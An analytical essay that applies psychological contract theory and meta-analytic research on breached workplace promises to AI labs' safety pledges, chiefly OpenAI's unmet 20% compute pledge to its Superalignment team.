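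The objection holds for the accountant. Rousseau's definition requires a belief about an *exchange*, and he gave nothing in return for the factory. An OpenAI employee who read the 2023 post, approved of it and did nothing differently is in much the same position. When she learns of the shortfall, she has at most an unmet expectation. The case is different for a researcher who took less money to join the team, or stayed on it, because a manager had cited the pledge. A company can make a pledge to the public and its staff at once, and if its managers use that pledge to hire people, it can't easily claim afterwards that the pledge was meant only for the public.

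Rousseau goes further, since in her account the employee's belief is enough even if the employer denies the promise. This suits her aim of explaining behaviour. A researcher who believes the company promised her compute will be just as angry whether or not a lawyer would agree that it did.

Critics reply that almost any disappointment then counts as a breach, which is the confusion between promises and expectations that Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall complain about. Aldossari and colleagues, who think implicit promises are important, still quote earlier work that describes the idea as only "vaguely described". The same confusion can affect the data, as in the Chinese hospital study. Deng and colleagues asked staff to describe the ideological obligations they expected of the hospital, and the answers quoted or paraphrased either its mission statements or the Chinese version of the Hippocratic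 Oath. Doctors and nurses swear that oath, not the hospital, so some of the breaches in the study may be cases in which the hospital fell short of medical ethics without having promised anything.

Rousseau's phrase "shaped by the organization" partly answers this, since it requires the belief to come from something the employer said or did. Beyond that, the two sides are mostly asking different questions. Knowing what a researcher believes is enough to predict whether she will become discouraged or start answering recruiters' messages, but judging whether the company wronged her also requires knowing what it said, who repeated it to her and what she gave in return.

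Members of the Superalignment team who stayed because of the pledge have a good case on both counts, because OpenAI wrote down a number and their own managers had signed the post. The charter is a harder case because it promises priority for safety research without saying how much, so two employees could read the same budget and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

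## How employees notice a shortfall and decide what it means

A researcher who believes her lab promised her compute may not find out for months that it is delivering less, and she may not mind when she does. Morrison and Robinson built their 1997 model to explain why some shortfalls anger employees and others draw no complaint. In their account, the employer first falls short of what the employee believes it promised. She then notices the gap, compares it with what she has given the employer, and works out why it happened. The process can stop at any of these steps.

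Suppose a lab with 50,000 chips tells its safety team that the team will have 1,000 of them, and a year later it has 400.

### Why an employer falls short

Morrison and Robinson trace a shortfall to either reneging or incongruence. Reneging is knowingly breaking a promise because the employer can't or won't keep it. A lab may be unable to provide the chips it promised because its supplier ships half the order, or it may have the chips but be unwilling to provide them because an executive decides to use them for a product launch. Incongruence means the two sides understood the promise differently. The executive may have meant 400 chips in the first year and 1,000 in the second, while the team heard 1,000 from the start. A researcher from a university, where a grant is a fixed sum, may also see a number as an entitlement when a product manager treats it as a planning figure.

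When a lab doesn't deliver promised compute, it is hard to tell whether it couldn't or wouldn't. A bankrupt firm can't pay a bonus, but a lab with 50,000 chips can nearly always find another 600 by taking them from paying customers or from the next model. When its executives say they can't, they usually mean that other projects would lose too much. That may be true, but a lab that promises a team a fixed amount has already agreed to take it from something else. Ordinary competition for chips is therefore a weak excuse. An unexpected loss of capacity is a better one, because the lab could not have allowed for it when it made the promise.

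In the model, an employer's unwillingness to keep a promise depends partly on power, because breaking its word is less risky when the people affected can't punish it. That fits what sources told Kahn, that OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever stopped working there. Refusing the team compute then became easier, though it still needed as much as before.

### Noticing the gap

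An employee is more likely to notice a shortfall when it stands out (salience) and when she is actively looking for one (vigilance). A large gap in something she needs every day stands out more than a small gap in something she rarely uses. An explicit promise also makes the gap easier to see, because she remembers what to compare with. She looks harder when she is uncertain about her employer or has stopped trusting it. She may look less if the answer would be painful, as it might be for someone who has just moved her family across the country to take the job.

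Safety researchers need little vigilance to notice a compute shortfall. Software counts the chips, and a researcher whose experiment needs 500 of them knows by the afternoon whether it is running. Because OpenAI budgeted quarterly, a four-year pledge would have come up about sixteen times, and each refused request in between gave the Superalignment team another reminder, with a date and usually a name attached. Few employees waiting for a promised promotion get such regular evidence of whether the promise is being kept.

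Employees can also notice a shortfall by comparing their resources with their colleagues'. Teams that share a large cluster of linked chips can often see who is using it. Cassar and colleagues connect this kind of comparison with equity theory, which holds that people judge what they get for what they put in against what others in a similar position get for theirs. A safety researcher might have accepted 400 chips as normal until she saw a product team of the same size running on 3,000.

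Still, counting chips shows her only what the team received. To judge whether that is a shortfall, she also needs to know how much was promised and by when. Cassar and colleagues point out that employees have beliefs about when an employer will deliver, as well as what it will deliver, and are more likely to see very long delays as a breach. The 20% pledge had no yearly schedule, so its one clear deadline was July 2027.

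A pledge such as "safety is our priority" is much harder to check. It sets no amount or deadline, and almost any single event is compatible with it. If the lab launches a model before a safety team has finished its tests, executives can reply that the remaining tests were minor. If the lab rejects a hiring request, they can point to the three people it hired in the spring. An employee has to see a pattern in such events, and two colleagues at the same lab may see it a year apart or not at all.

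*The tremors of interconnected triggers over time* describes connected triggers that build up pressure until they pass a threshold, when the employee perceives a breach even though no single event caused it. For a vague safety pledge, this suggests that an employee may go a long time without perceiving a breach, then find it hard to say when she decided the lab had broken its promise. The lab may also struggle to change her mind, because it has no figure it could publish to show that she is wrong.

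### Comparing the two sides of the bargain

Once she has noticed the gap, the employee compares it with her side of the exchange. Hofmans (2017), in *Modeling Psychological Contract Violation using Dual Regime Models*, quotes the 1997 definition, in which the employer has failed to meet its obligations "in a manner commensurate with one's contributions". One can write the comparison as two ratios:

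- Employer's ratio = what the employer delivered ÷ what the employer promised
- Employee's ratio = what the employee delivered ÷ what the employee promised

The employee perceives a breach when the employer has kept a clearly smaller share of its promises than she has kept of hers. If both sides kept 90%, neither has much to complain about.

Suppose the safety team promised five studies in return for its 1,000 chips and finished two. Comparisons of what was promised with what was delivered depend heavily on who makes them.

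| Who counts, and how | Lab's ratio | Team's ratio | Team's ratio minus lab's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who counts effort, since everyone worked the agreed hours | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A researcher who counts effort after the team worked a quarter more than the agreed hours | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| A manager who counts finished studies | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 0 |
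| An executive who meant 400 chips this year and counts finished studies | 400 ÷ 400 = 1.0 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | −0.6 |

The researchers in the first two rows perceive a breach, the manager thinks both sides fell equally short, and the executive thinks the team has let the lab down, even though they all counted the chips correctly.

The manager's row shows a problem with applying the comparison to compute, because a shortage of chips limits what a safety team can deliver. If the manager cites the two finished studies as evidence that the lab owes nothing more, he may be blaming the team for the lab's shortfall. Effort is a fairer measure here, although people tend to overrate their own effort, and some teams would have missed their targets however many chips they had.

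The model doesn't specify which contributions to count, so the ratios cannot settle such a dispute, but they are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. In the table, the researcher and the manager disagree about the team's contribution, while the executive also disagrees about the promise.

### How much shortfall people tolerate

René Schalk and Robert Roe argued in 2007 that people don't keep accounts this carefully, and they are probably right. In their dynamic model, which Hofmans draws on, employees give little thought to the psychological contract until an event disturbs it. Each person has acceptance limits, treats anything inside them as normal variation, and starts to ask what has happened only when an event falls outside them. Thomas Rigotti took a similar view in his 2009 work on thresholds, in which some deviations stay within a zone of acceptance and cause no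 reaction.

An employee tolerates some gap between the lab's ratio and her own. Suppose a researcher who has kept her side in full will accept a gap of 0.2. A cut from 1,000 chips to 850 leaves the lab's ratio at 0.85, and she gets on with her work. Another cut of the same size brings it to 0.7, and she begins to ask why. On a strict reading of the ratios, both cuts would have added to her sense of breach, but on the threshold account the first may have had no visible effect, which could easily mislead an executive watching for complaints.

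Diary studies give differing estimates of how often employees notice shortfalls. Conway and Briner (2002), in *A daily diary study of affective responses to psychological contract breach*, had employees record broken and exceeded promises each day, which left much less time for memory to distort their answers. Later papers cite the study as finding that employees perceive a breach at least once a week. Hofmans, however, calls breaches infrequent and cites research by Bal and colleagues in which participants reported a violation in only 19% of weeks, or about ten weeks a year.

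These figures are less far apart than they look. Employees asked to record any broken promise in a diary will include minor lapses, such as a manager forgetting to send a document, but they probably won't count these when asked about the whole psychological contract. Robinson and Rousseau's 55% comes from graduates who looked back over two years and judged their employer overall. If every minor lapse had counted towards that judgment, the figure should have been close to 100%. The most likely explanation is that employees forgive or forget most small breaches, as the threshold account predicts, but the studies can't confirm this because they asked different people different questions.

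*An event-based approach to psychological contracts*, another daily diary study, argues that even one broken promise can lead an employee to look for its cause and can affect her general view of whether the employer keeps its word. Its results generally supported its hypotheses. For a safety team, one refused request could therefore be both a small breach and evidence about whether the lab will keep its larger pledge.

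### Silence has two meanings

Researchers have had trouble testing the steps of the model separately. Robinson and Morrison applied it in a longitudinal study in 2000, but Hofmans complained in 2017 that few studies had examined violation as a two-stage process.

He proposed a statistical remedy. Employees would rate their disappointment, frustration and distress with the employer each day, from 0 for none to 5 for a very great extent, and most of the answers would be 0. In one model, the hurdle model, a 0 always means that nothing crossed the employee's limits. In the other, the zero-inflated model, a 0 can also come from an employee whose limits were crossed but who felt no anger. The chance of a 0 is then

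P(0) = φ + (1 − φ) × e^(−λ)

where φ is the chance that nothing crossed her limits, and λ sets how strong her feelings tend to be if something did. Take φ as 0.8 and λ as 1.5, which are invented values. The second term is 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.04, so she reports no anger on about 84 days out of 100. On roughly four of those days she believed that the employer had gone too far and wasn't angry about it.

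Hofmans demonstrated the method on fabricated data, so his paper offers no evidence about which model describes real employees better. He does say that most theories support the second, since they allow for a breach without violation. The distinction matters in a lab because an executive who hears no complaints from a safety team can't tell whether the team is satisfied with its allocation or has concluded that the lab broke its promise and decided for now not to mind.

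### From breach to anger

In the last step the employee works out what the breach means. In the 1997 model, as quoted by Cassar and colleagues, violation occurs only if she believes she has "made contributions that have not been reciprocated as promised". How angry she becomes then depends on how much she lost, why she thinks the breach happened, and whether the employer treated her fairly during it. Morrison and Robinson expected employees to react worse to a breach they consider intentional.

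Hofmans notes that, in the 1997 model, an employee can interpret a shortfall without being aware that she is doing so, so she may feel betrayed before she can say why. He concludes that researchers can't expect people to reconstruct the process reliably. This is a reason for some caution about the accounts safety researchers give after they resign. They may report accurately that they were angry and that compute was short, but be less reliable about which refusal changed their minds.

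Employees' reactions also depend on their personality and their employer's reputation. Hofmans cites research suggesting that people high in neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotion, run into more negative situations and react to them more strongly. According to Morrison and Robinson, an unmet promise provokes more intense feelings at an organization that professes integrity and concern for its employees than at one known for treating them badly. If the same is true of professed concern for the public, a lab that recruits people by citing its commitment to safety should expect more anger over 600 missing chips than a lab that never claimed to care about safety.

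Employees may blame a breach on the organization or on its circumstances. *It is your fault! How blame attributions of breach predict employees' reactions* links blaming the organization with employees' emotional commitment to it, and questions the assumption that people always respond negatively to a breach. It also acknowledges that employees can blame a particular person, such as a supervisor, a coworker or themselves. Blaming a person seems likely when the breach involves compute, because refusals come from named people. A member of the Superalignment team who heard about the refusals only from McGrew could have blamed him rather than the organization.

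### Scarcity, misunderstanding or bad faith

Three researchers on the same team could therefore look at the same 400 chips and reach three different conclusions. One thinks the lab is short of chips and is doing what it can, so she may be disappointed but not angry. Another thinks the team misread the promise and wants somebody to clear it up. The third believes the lab never meant to deliver. When the reasons are unclear, people rely on their colleagues' interpretations, so the most persuasive of the three may convince the others, whether or not the explanation is correct.

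The table lists facts that would help to decide between them. A lab could find these facts in its own records, but the team would see few of them.

| Explanation | Facts that would support it | Facts that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A supplier shipped late, every team lost a similar share, and the safety team's share recovered when the chips arrived | Other teams' allocations grew in the quarters when the lab refused the safety team |
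| Misunderstanding | A budget or email from the time of the promise gives the lower figure or the later date | Executives knew how the team had understood the promise and didn't correct it |
| Bad faith | No budget ever provided for the promise, or recruiters kept citing it after executives had given up on it | The lab cut projects it valued in order to deliver part of the promise |

The public evidence about OpenAI fits more than one row. The disagreement over how to calculate the 20% leaves room for misunderstanding, while the repeated refusals suggest reneging, since the people who turned down the requests almost certainly knew they were doing so. Murati's reported view that the commitment had never been realistic also points to reneging, depending on when she reached it. If OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that they couldn't deliver, they announced a promise they expected to break,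 but if they realized it the following spring, they had misjudged what they could provide. It would help most to know what the other teams received in the same quarters, because that would show whether everyone was short or only the safety researchers.

The lab and the team can honestly understand a pledge differently as long as nobody compares their interpretations. Once researchers ask how the lab calculates the 20%, its executives know that the two sides may disagree. If the executives then leave the question open and keep refusing requests, the team has good reason to stop treating the shortfall as a misunderstanding.

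## How strongly breach is tied to lost trust, commitment and the wish to leave

A researcher who decides that her lab has broken its promise about compute may stop trusting its executives and start thinking about other jobs. Organizational psychologists have studied the link between breach and such reactions in well over a hundred surveys. The results are fairly consistent for employees' feelings and thoughts, but much less so for their behavior.

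### Trust before and after a breach

Most of these surveys question people who have already had time to be disappointed. Sandra Robinson's *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996) is more useful than most because it measured trust before anything had gone wrong. Robinson surveyed 125 newly hired managers just after they accepted the job, then again at 18 and 30 months. Managers who trusted their employer more at the start perceived less breach at 18 months. Among those who perceived a breach, managers who had started with little trust lost more of it than those who had started with a lot.

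Early trust therefore made managers less likely to conclude that the employer had broken a promise, and it reduced the effect on them if they did. Because Robinson relied on the managers' own reports of what they had received, her results can't show whether trusting managers overlooked shortfalls or had picked better employers.

Suppose a lab refuses the same request for chips from two researchers on its safety team. One joined because she admired the lab's leaders, and the other had doubts from the start. Robinson's results suggest that the doubter is more likely to see a broken promise and to lose what trust she had. This seems to conflict with Morrison and Robinson's expectation that a broken promise provokes stronger feelings when the employer professes integrity. Both could be right, since a trusting employee might be furious and still give the lab another chance, but Robinson's sample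 of 125 managers is too small to settle the question.

### From breach to feeling to behaviour

A meta-analysis gives a steadier estimate by averaging the results of many studies, with more weight on the larger ones. Zhao, Wayne and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes*, did this for eight outcomes and arranged them in a chain:

1. The employee perceives a breach.
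2. She has feelings about it, namely violation and mistrust of management.
3. Those feelings change three attitudes: her satisfaction with the job, her commitment (how attached she is to the organization) and her turnover intention.
4. Her attitudes change how well she does her job, how much she helps beyond her job description, and whether she leaves. Researchers call the first two in-role performance and organizational citizenship behaviour.

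The order comes from affective events theory, which holds that events at work set off emotions, which then shape how people think about their jobs and what they do. At a lab, a researcher whose request is refused might get angry, think less of the company as a result, and some weeks later stop volunteering to review other teams' launch plans.

Zhao and colleagues tested the chain with structural equation modelling, which checks whether the correlations among variables match those a proposed chain would produce. The results supported the idea that breach affects attitudes and behaviour through feelings.

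That support is weaker than it sounds, because other causal chains can fit similar data. In 2008 Topa Cantisano, Morales Domínguez and Depolo pooled 41 samples in *Psychological contract breach and outcomes*. They proposed that breach lowers trust and commitment, and that these two losses explain its whole link with satisfaction, citizenship behaviour, performance and the wish to leave. In their model lost commitment helps to produce dissatisfaction and the wish to leave, whereas Zhao and colleagues put commitment, satisfaction and the wish to leave at the same step. Both accounts may be roughly true, but correlations alone can't establish which change came first.

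### What a correlation of .42 means

Zhao and colleagues put the corrected correlation between breach and turnover intention at .42. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together in perfect step. The correction deals with noise in the questionnaires. Someone who misreads a question or answers in a passing bad mood gives a score that differs from her real view, and such errors hide part of the relationship. Researchers express the quality of a questionnaire as its reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that isn't noise, and adjust for it:

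corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the breach measure × reliability of the outcome measure)

The average observed correlation between breach and turnover intention was .34. If both questionnaires had a reliability of .81, an illustrative value, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to .34 ÷ .81, or .42. A lab surveying its own staff would find something closer to the observed figure, because the corrected one estimates the correlation under perfect measurement.

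To put this in plainer terms, split a workforce into the half that perceives more breach and the half that perceives less. If breach and the wish to leave both follow bell curves, the share of the high-breach half whose wish to leave is above the median is

share = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For .42 the share is 64%, against 36% in the low-breach half. With the observed .34, the shares are 61% and 39%, and with no relationship both would be 50%. A manager who knew only that a researcher perceived more breach than most of her colleagues could therefore guess which side of the median her wish to leave was on, and be right nearly two times in three. Being above the median can still mean a very mild wish to leave if most of the staff are content.

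For mistrust, with a corrected correlation of .65, the same calculation gives 73% and 27%. For citizenship behaviour, at .14, it gives 54% and 46%, a difference too small to notice in a team of 25.

### How well the figures hold up

More recent pooled studies draw on many more surveys. *The impact of economic factors on the relationships between psychological contract breach* (Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues, 2020) covers 134 studies, and *Psychological Contract Breach, Job Attitude and Behaviours Across Cultures* (2020), by the same team, covers 176. Every outcome in the table is worded so that a higher number means a closer link between breach and something bad for the employer.

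| Outcome | Zhao and colleagues, 2007 | Topa Cantisano and colleagues, 2008 | Jayaweera and colleagues, two papers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | strong | not covered | not covered |
| Mistrust | .65 | .51 | not covered |
| Lower job satisfaction | strong | .43 | not covered |
| Lower commitment | .38 | .40 | .35 |
| Turnover intention | .42 | .33 | .34 |
| Weaker in-role performance | .24 | .08 | .22 |
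| Less citizenship behaviour | .14 | .32 | .24 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | not covered | not covered | .26 |
| Actual turnover | .06 | not covered | .18, doubtful |

QIC-WD calls two of the 2007 results "strong". Topa Cantisano and colleagues corrected only for noise in the breach measure, because most studies did not report how reliable their outcome measures were. Their own figures should therefore be slightly low.

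The figures for commitment are nearly the same in all three columns. For turnover intention, the observed average barely changed, from .34 in 2007 to .32 in 2020, so most of the apparent weakening of its link to breach comes from the correction.

The large totals in the 2020 papers overstate the evidence. *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach and outcome* explains how such totals arise.

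That paper, published in 2021, includes 134 results from 95 articles. A survey that measured both performance and turnover intention counts twice. The 176 results come from 113 articles and include the same 34 results on performance and the same 61 on turnover intention. The three papers with nearly matching figures therefore mostly analyse the same evidence.

Actual turnover has the weakest result in the table. Zhao and colleagues had only five samples with 730 people, and their interval for the correlation ran from −.12 to .23, so they could not rule out that breach has no link with leaving. The accepted manuscript of the 2020 paper, *Economic Factors and Psychological Contract Breach*, gives a correlation of .18 from six samples with 6,869 people, but the 95% confidence interval it prints, .07 to .12, doesn't contain .18. The interval centres on about .10, which may be closer to the right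 value. In a longer manuscript of the paper, the researchers advise caution about this result because two more studies that found no link would be enough to overturn it. Whether people who want to leave actually do so depends on much besides breach, including whether a better job is available.

The correlation between breach and turnover intention also varies widely. In the 2020 data, the range meant to contain 90% of the true correlations runs from .02 to .70. At .02, the half of a workforce that perceives more breach would be about as keen to leave as the other half. At .70, about three-quarters of that high-breach half would be keener to leave than the workforce median. No one has estimated where AI labs fall in that range.

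Researchers have tried to explain the spread, with modest success:

- **Age.** Bal, De Lange and colleagues (2008), in *Psychological contract breach and job attitudes*, pooled 60 studies. Breach went with a larger loss of trust and commitment among younger workers, and with a larger loss of satisfaction among older ones. Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria (2022), in *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes*, a review of earlier reviews, note that age explained very little of the variation, and that two other meta-analyses found its influence negligible.
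- **Length of service.** The same review reports weaker reactions among employees who had been with the organization longer. Staff at a fast-growing lab have mostly been there a short time, so this would point to somewhat stronger reactions.
- **Kind of promise.** QIC-WD's summary of the 2007 results links relational breach more closely with dissatisfaction and the wish to leave, and transactional breach more closely with lost commitment. The longer 2020 manuscript found almost no difference for turnover intention, .38 against .40, but had only two studies of each kind.
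- **The economy.** Where unemployment was higher, breach had a weaker link with poor performance but a stronger one with the wish to leave. Jayaweera and colleagues had expected both links to weaken. They suggest that people in a bad job market keep working well while they look for a way out.

Topa and colleagues scored the reviews they covered on an 11-point quality checklist, and the meta-analyses got between 4.5 and 6.5. The most common failing was not assessing the quality of the original surveys. Topa and colleagues call their conclusions about the impact of breach "tentative", but elsewhere they describe its negative effect as a firm conclusion. Topa had also led two of the meta-analyses under review.

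### Judging the promise and judging the person

A broken safety pledge can also change what employees think of the executive who made it. Tony Simons, a management researcher, calls the perceived match between a leader's words and deeds behavioural integrity. It doesn't depend on whether the leader's values are good. An executive who gives chips to product teams instead of safety researchers has high behavioural integrity if they had said products come first, but low behavioural integrity if they had praised safety research.

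*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* pools 35 samples on behavioural integrity and compares the results with the 2007 figures for breach. Behavioural integrity correlated at .56 with commitment, against .38 for breach. The correlations with trust were .78 and .65, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected breach to have the closer link with both, because it concerns the employee's own livelihood. Behavioural integrity was also more closely linked to citizenship behaviour, at .26 against .14, and about equally linked to in-role performance.

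The .78 needs some discounting because judging a leader's word reliable is very close to trusting him, so the surveys may partly have measured the same opinion twice. The researchers make a similar point when they try to explain the result.

They also found a link between behavioural integrity and performance that trust and commitment didn't account for. They suggest, but did not test directly, that employees work better when they can tell from a leader's statements what to expect. This is plausible for safety research, where a team that can't rely on an announced allocation of 500 chips may choose a smaller experiment instead of spending a month preparing one that needs them all.

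Behavioural integrity also covers people outside the exchange. An engineer on a product team who gave up nothing for the 20% pledge has not suffered a breach, but the missed pledge can still change how much she believes the next announcement. How much one missed pledge would lower her opinion is unknown, because the meta-analysis looked only at patterns of behaviour and left out studies of single broken promises.

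### The psychological contract of safety

Walker and Hutton (2006), in *The Application of the Psychological Contract to Workplace Safety*, studied what employees in retail and manufacturing said during safety training. The workers described a two-way bargain, in which the employer owed them things such as safe conditions and they owed careful work in return. Walker and Hutton called these beliefs the psychological contract of safety, a name that suggests this line of research deals directly with safety pledges.

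The contract concerns the workers' own safety, as when a technician in a lab's data centre believes the company promised her proper protection from high-voltage equipment. A researcher whose team was promised chips to study dangerous model behaviour has a different kind of contract, because the people she wants to protect are mostly outside the company.

Workers who treat safety as a bargain may become less careful if they think their employer has neglected its side. But a safety researcher who responded to a refused request by testing models less carefully would harm the cause she was angry about. The Chinese hospital staff in Deng and colleagues' study are probably a better guide to her behaviour than factory workers. After an ideological breach, those staff tended, if anything, to do slightly more for patients.

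### Does breach cause the damage?

These correlations may partly reflect the effect of job attitudes on perceived breach. An employee who already dislikes her job may be quicker to see a broken promise. Robinson found direct evidence of this in managers, whose trust on joining predicted how much breach they perceived 18 months later. *Economic Factors and Psychological Contract Breach* also cites a 2013 study in which psychological contracts and job attitudes influenced each other.

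Trust on joining could explain part of the pooled correlation of .34 between breach and the wish to leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that early trust has a correlation of −.4 with later breach and −.4 with the later wish to leave. Those two links would produce a correlation of .16 between breach and the wish to leave even if breach had no effect. Adjusting the pooled .34 for early trust would then leave about .21, so breach would still matter, but noticeably less than the published averages suggest.

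The way researchers collect the answers adds to the problem, because in most studies the same person rates the employer's promises and her own attitudes in one questionnaire, and a bad week can lower both ratings. The largest correlations in the table are for feelings and attitudes, which only the employee can report, and the smallest is for leaving, which an employer can check in its records. Topa and colleagues argue that this is because attitudes respond more directly to the breach, while behaviour also depends on circumstances such as other job offers. That is reasonable, but having one person answer both sets of questions would produce the same pattern, and the pooled figures can't separate the two explanations.

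Studies that follow people over time solve part of this problem. The database behind the 2020 and 2021 papers includes 15 of them, but its averages combine them with one-off surveys. Robinson measured people's trust at the start and found that breach went with a later fall in trust, which is hard to explain by early distrust alone. Deng and colleagues' hospital study and Nielsen and colleagues' follow-up of alumni also collected data more than once, and found only tiny effects on extra help and on leaving. In Conway and Briner's daily diaries, a bad day can still affect how someone fills in an entry.

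Topa and colleagues welcome experiments because they can show cause and effect. Researchers can describe a job to volunteers and tell a randomly chosen half that the employer broke a promise, so that neither group starts out more distrustful than the other. But the volunteers are only imagining an employer, and they can say they would resign over a shortage of chips without giving up any unvested shares.

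Breach probably does some damage to trust and makes people keener to leave, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Leike's resignation shows why the effect is hard to measure in a single case. His long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders may have made the compute shortage look like a broken promise, or the shortage may have turned a tolerable disagreement into a reason to resign. A questionnaire in his final week could not have distinguished between these explanations, because his answers would have been the same either way.

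## Whether a broken promise does more harm than no promise

Leike might have resigned over a shortage of compute even if OpenAI had never pledged a specific amount. A common view is that the pledge made things worse, and that a lab that doubts it can deliver would do better to promise nothing. This view can be tested, because it implies that when two employees receive the same amount, the one who was promised more will be angrier, trust her employer less, or be keener to leave.

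Suppose two safety teams at different labs each get 2% of their lab's compute, but one lab had pledged 20% and the other had never mentioned a figure. If a broken promise does more harm than no promise, the team with the broken pledge will be unhappier, and the promise alone will account for the difference. Defenders of this claim often compare a team whose lab broke a 20% pledge with a team whose lab kept one. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the promise, because the team with the kept pledge also has ten times the share of compute.

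### Why a breach score can't test the claim

A bad score on the usual breach questionnaires can come from a large promise or a small delivery. The pooled correlations between breach and the wish to leave could therefore arise even if promises had no influence and people just wanted to leave employers that gave them little. ABC News' *Does Your Boss Break Promises?* (2009) pointed out that earlier studies mostly recorded workers' perceptions of broken promises without establishing what the employers had promised.

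An obvious improvement is to ask about the promise and the delivery separately, then subtract one from the other. Let P be the percentage of compute that the lab promised a team, D the percentage it delivered, and S the team's satisfaction with the lab on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference-score model is

S = a − b × (P − D)

where a is satisfaction when there is no gap and b is the number of points lost for each percentage point of shortfall. Multiplying out the bracket gives

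S = a − bP + bD

The same b now applies to both the promise and the delivery, so the model assumes that an extra point of promise does exactly as much harm as an extra point of delivery does good. It therefore can't test whether promises matter less than deliveries. It also gives the same score to a team that was promised and received 2% as to a team that was promised and received 20%, because the gap is zero in both cases.

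Polynomial regression drops this assumption by giving each part its own coefficient:

S = b₀ + b₁P + b₂D + b₃P² + b₄PD + b₅D²

Researchers collect P, D and S from a few hundred people and fit the coefficients to their answers. The squared terms allow for curves, as when the first few points of compute help more than later ones. The product term PD lets the effect of a promise depend on how much arrives. The difference-score model is the special case in which b₁ = −b₂ and the last three coefficients are zero, so researchers can check whether their data fit it.

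To test the claim about broken promises, hold delivery at 2 and raise the promise from 0 to 20. Satisfaction then changes by

20b₁ + 400b₃ + 40b₄

and the claim is that this sum is negative. The coefficient on delivery, b₂, doesn't appear in it.

The table works through three cases with invented coefficients and no curves. The equation in each column assumes a different effect of promises.

| Case | Difference score: S = 60 − P + D | Small effect of promises: S = 44 − 0.2P + D | No effect of promises: S = 40 + D |
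|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of 20, delivery of 2 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| No promise, delivery of 2 | 62 | 46 | 42 |
| Promise of 20, delivery of 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In all three equations, the team with the broken pledge scores 18 points below the team with the kept one. The equations differ only in the result for the team with no pledge, which is 20 points happier than the team with the broken pledge in the first column, 4 points happier in the second and no happier in the third. Researchers can't distinguish between these equations by studying only employees whose employers made the same promise, however large the sample.

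The first column also implies, absurdly, that the team with 2% of the compute and no promise is slightly happier than the team with 20%, although it can run only about a tenth of the experiments.

If the relationship between promises and satisfaction is curved, a large promise can do more harm than a modest one. For example, if b₁ is 0.2, b₃ is −0.02 and b₄ is 0, a promise of 10 has no effect on satisfaction for a given level of delivery, while a promise of 20 lowers it by 4 points. Employees who expect executives to exaggerate a little might react roughly this way.

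### Two studies that separated promise from delivery

Lisa Schurer Lambert, Jeffrey Edwards and Daniel Cable used this kind of regression in *Breach and Fulfillment of the Psychological Contract* (2003). They surveyed temporary workers about what their employers had promised, and later about what the workers had received and how satisfied they were. The questions covered pay, recognition, relationships at work, variety, skill development and career training.

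What workers received affected their satisfaction much more than what employers had promised. Workers whose employer kept a large promise were also more satisfied than those whose employer kept a small one, which contradicts the difference-score model. Receiving more pay, recognition or friendly contact than promised tended to raise satisfaction, but too much variety or training could lower it, perhaps because some people take a temporary job hoping for something simple.

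Temporary workers are a weak guide to researchers who move across the country for a job, because temporary workers expect to leave soon and have less reason to care whether an employer keeps its word. Satisfaction is also only one reaction, and a person can be satisfied with her working conditions but trust her executives less than she did a year ago.

Montes and Zweig (2009), in *Do Promises Matter?*, tested the claim more directly. In two studies, they gave 558 undergraduates and then 441 employees scenarios about an imaginary employer, varying what it promised separately from what it delivered. In a third, they followed 383 employees over time and measured promises and deliveries in their actual jobs. People cared mainly about what the organization delivered, and promises had a negligible influence on their feelings of violation and on what they intended to do.

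More surprisingly, participants reported breach even when the employer had promised nothing, and their breach scores did not measure the gap between promise and delivery. In a university news release about the research, *Do promises matter to employees?, management study asks*, McGuffin writes that employees feel the employer has broken the psychological contract when they don't get what they think they should. Samantha Montes summed up their attitude as "show me the money".

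Montes and Zweig recognized that this is a serious problem for the whole field, because promises are supposed to distinguish a psychological contract from ordinary expectations. If people report a breach without a promise, the questionnaires may often measure general dissatisfaction with what an employer provides, or a moral view about what it should provide. A safety researcher at a lab that never pledged any compute could agree with a statement that the lab had failed to keep its promises, because she believes any company building such models should give safety work more chips. So a lab that promises nothing may still have staff who feel it has let them down.

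The result is not conclusive. The first two studies asked people to imagine an employer, and people can easily stay calm about a broken promise from an imaginary company. The third study covered real jobs, but employers that promise more usually deliver more too, so the effects of promising and delivering are hard to separate. Few ordinary employers deliver only a tenth of what they announced, so a regression on ordinary jobs provides little evidence about the first row of the table above.

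The studies are strong evidence against a large effect of promises, but their samples are too small for a "negligible" result to rule out a small one, like the 4 points in the middle column. With 383 people, a simple correlation has to reach about .10 before researchers can reliably tell it from zero.

The study *To what extent do perceptions of psychological contract breach and fulfillment fluctuate* shows that employees' views of what the employer owes them and of what it has delivered influence each other. After a year with few resources, someone may remember a smaller promise than she heard. A survey would then record a small promise and a small delivery, and the regression would understate the harm done by breaking the original promise. This is less likely with a published pledge of 20%, which anyone can look up.

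### Evidence that the promise matters

Robinson's study of newly hired managers supports the opposing view, that a broken promise does more harm than no promise. Managers who perceived a breach at 18 months contributed less to the firm later. Disappointment and loss of trust each accounted for some of the drop, which suggests that a broken promise does harm beyond that of an unmet expectation. The usual explanation is that a promise invites people to rely on someone's word, so an employer that breaks it loses credibility as well as withholding a benefit.

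All of these managers had been through hiring negotiations, however, and Robinson had no comparison group of managers whose employers had promised them nothing. A manager who got little training might have lost trust in the firm just for being stingy. The study shows that perceiving a breach is worse than being disappointed, but it can't show that the same treatment does more harm when the employer promised more.

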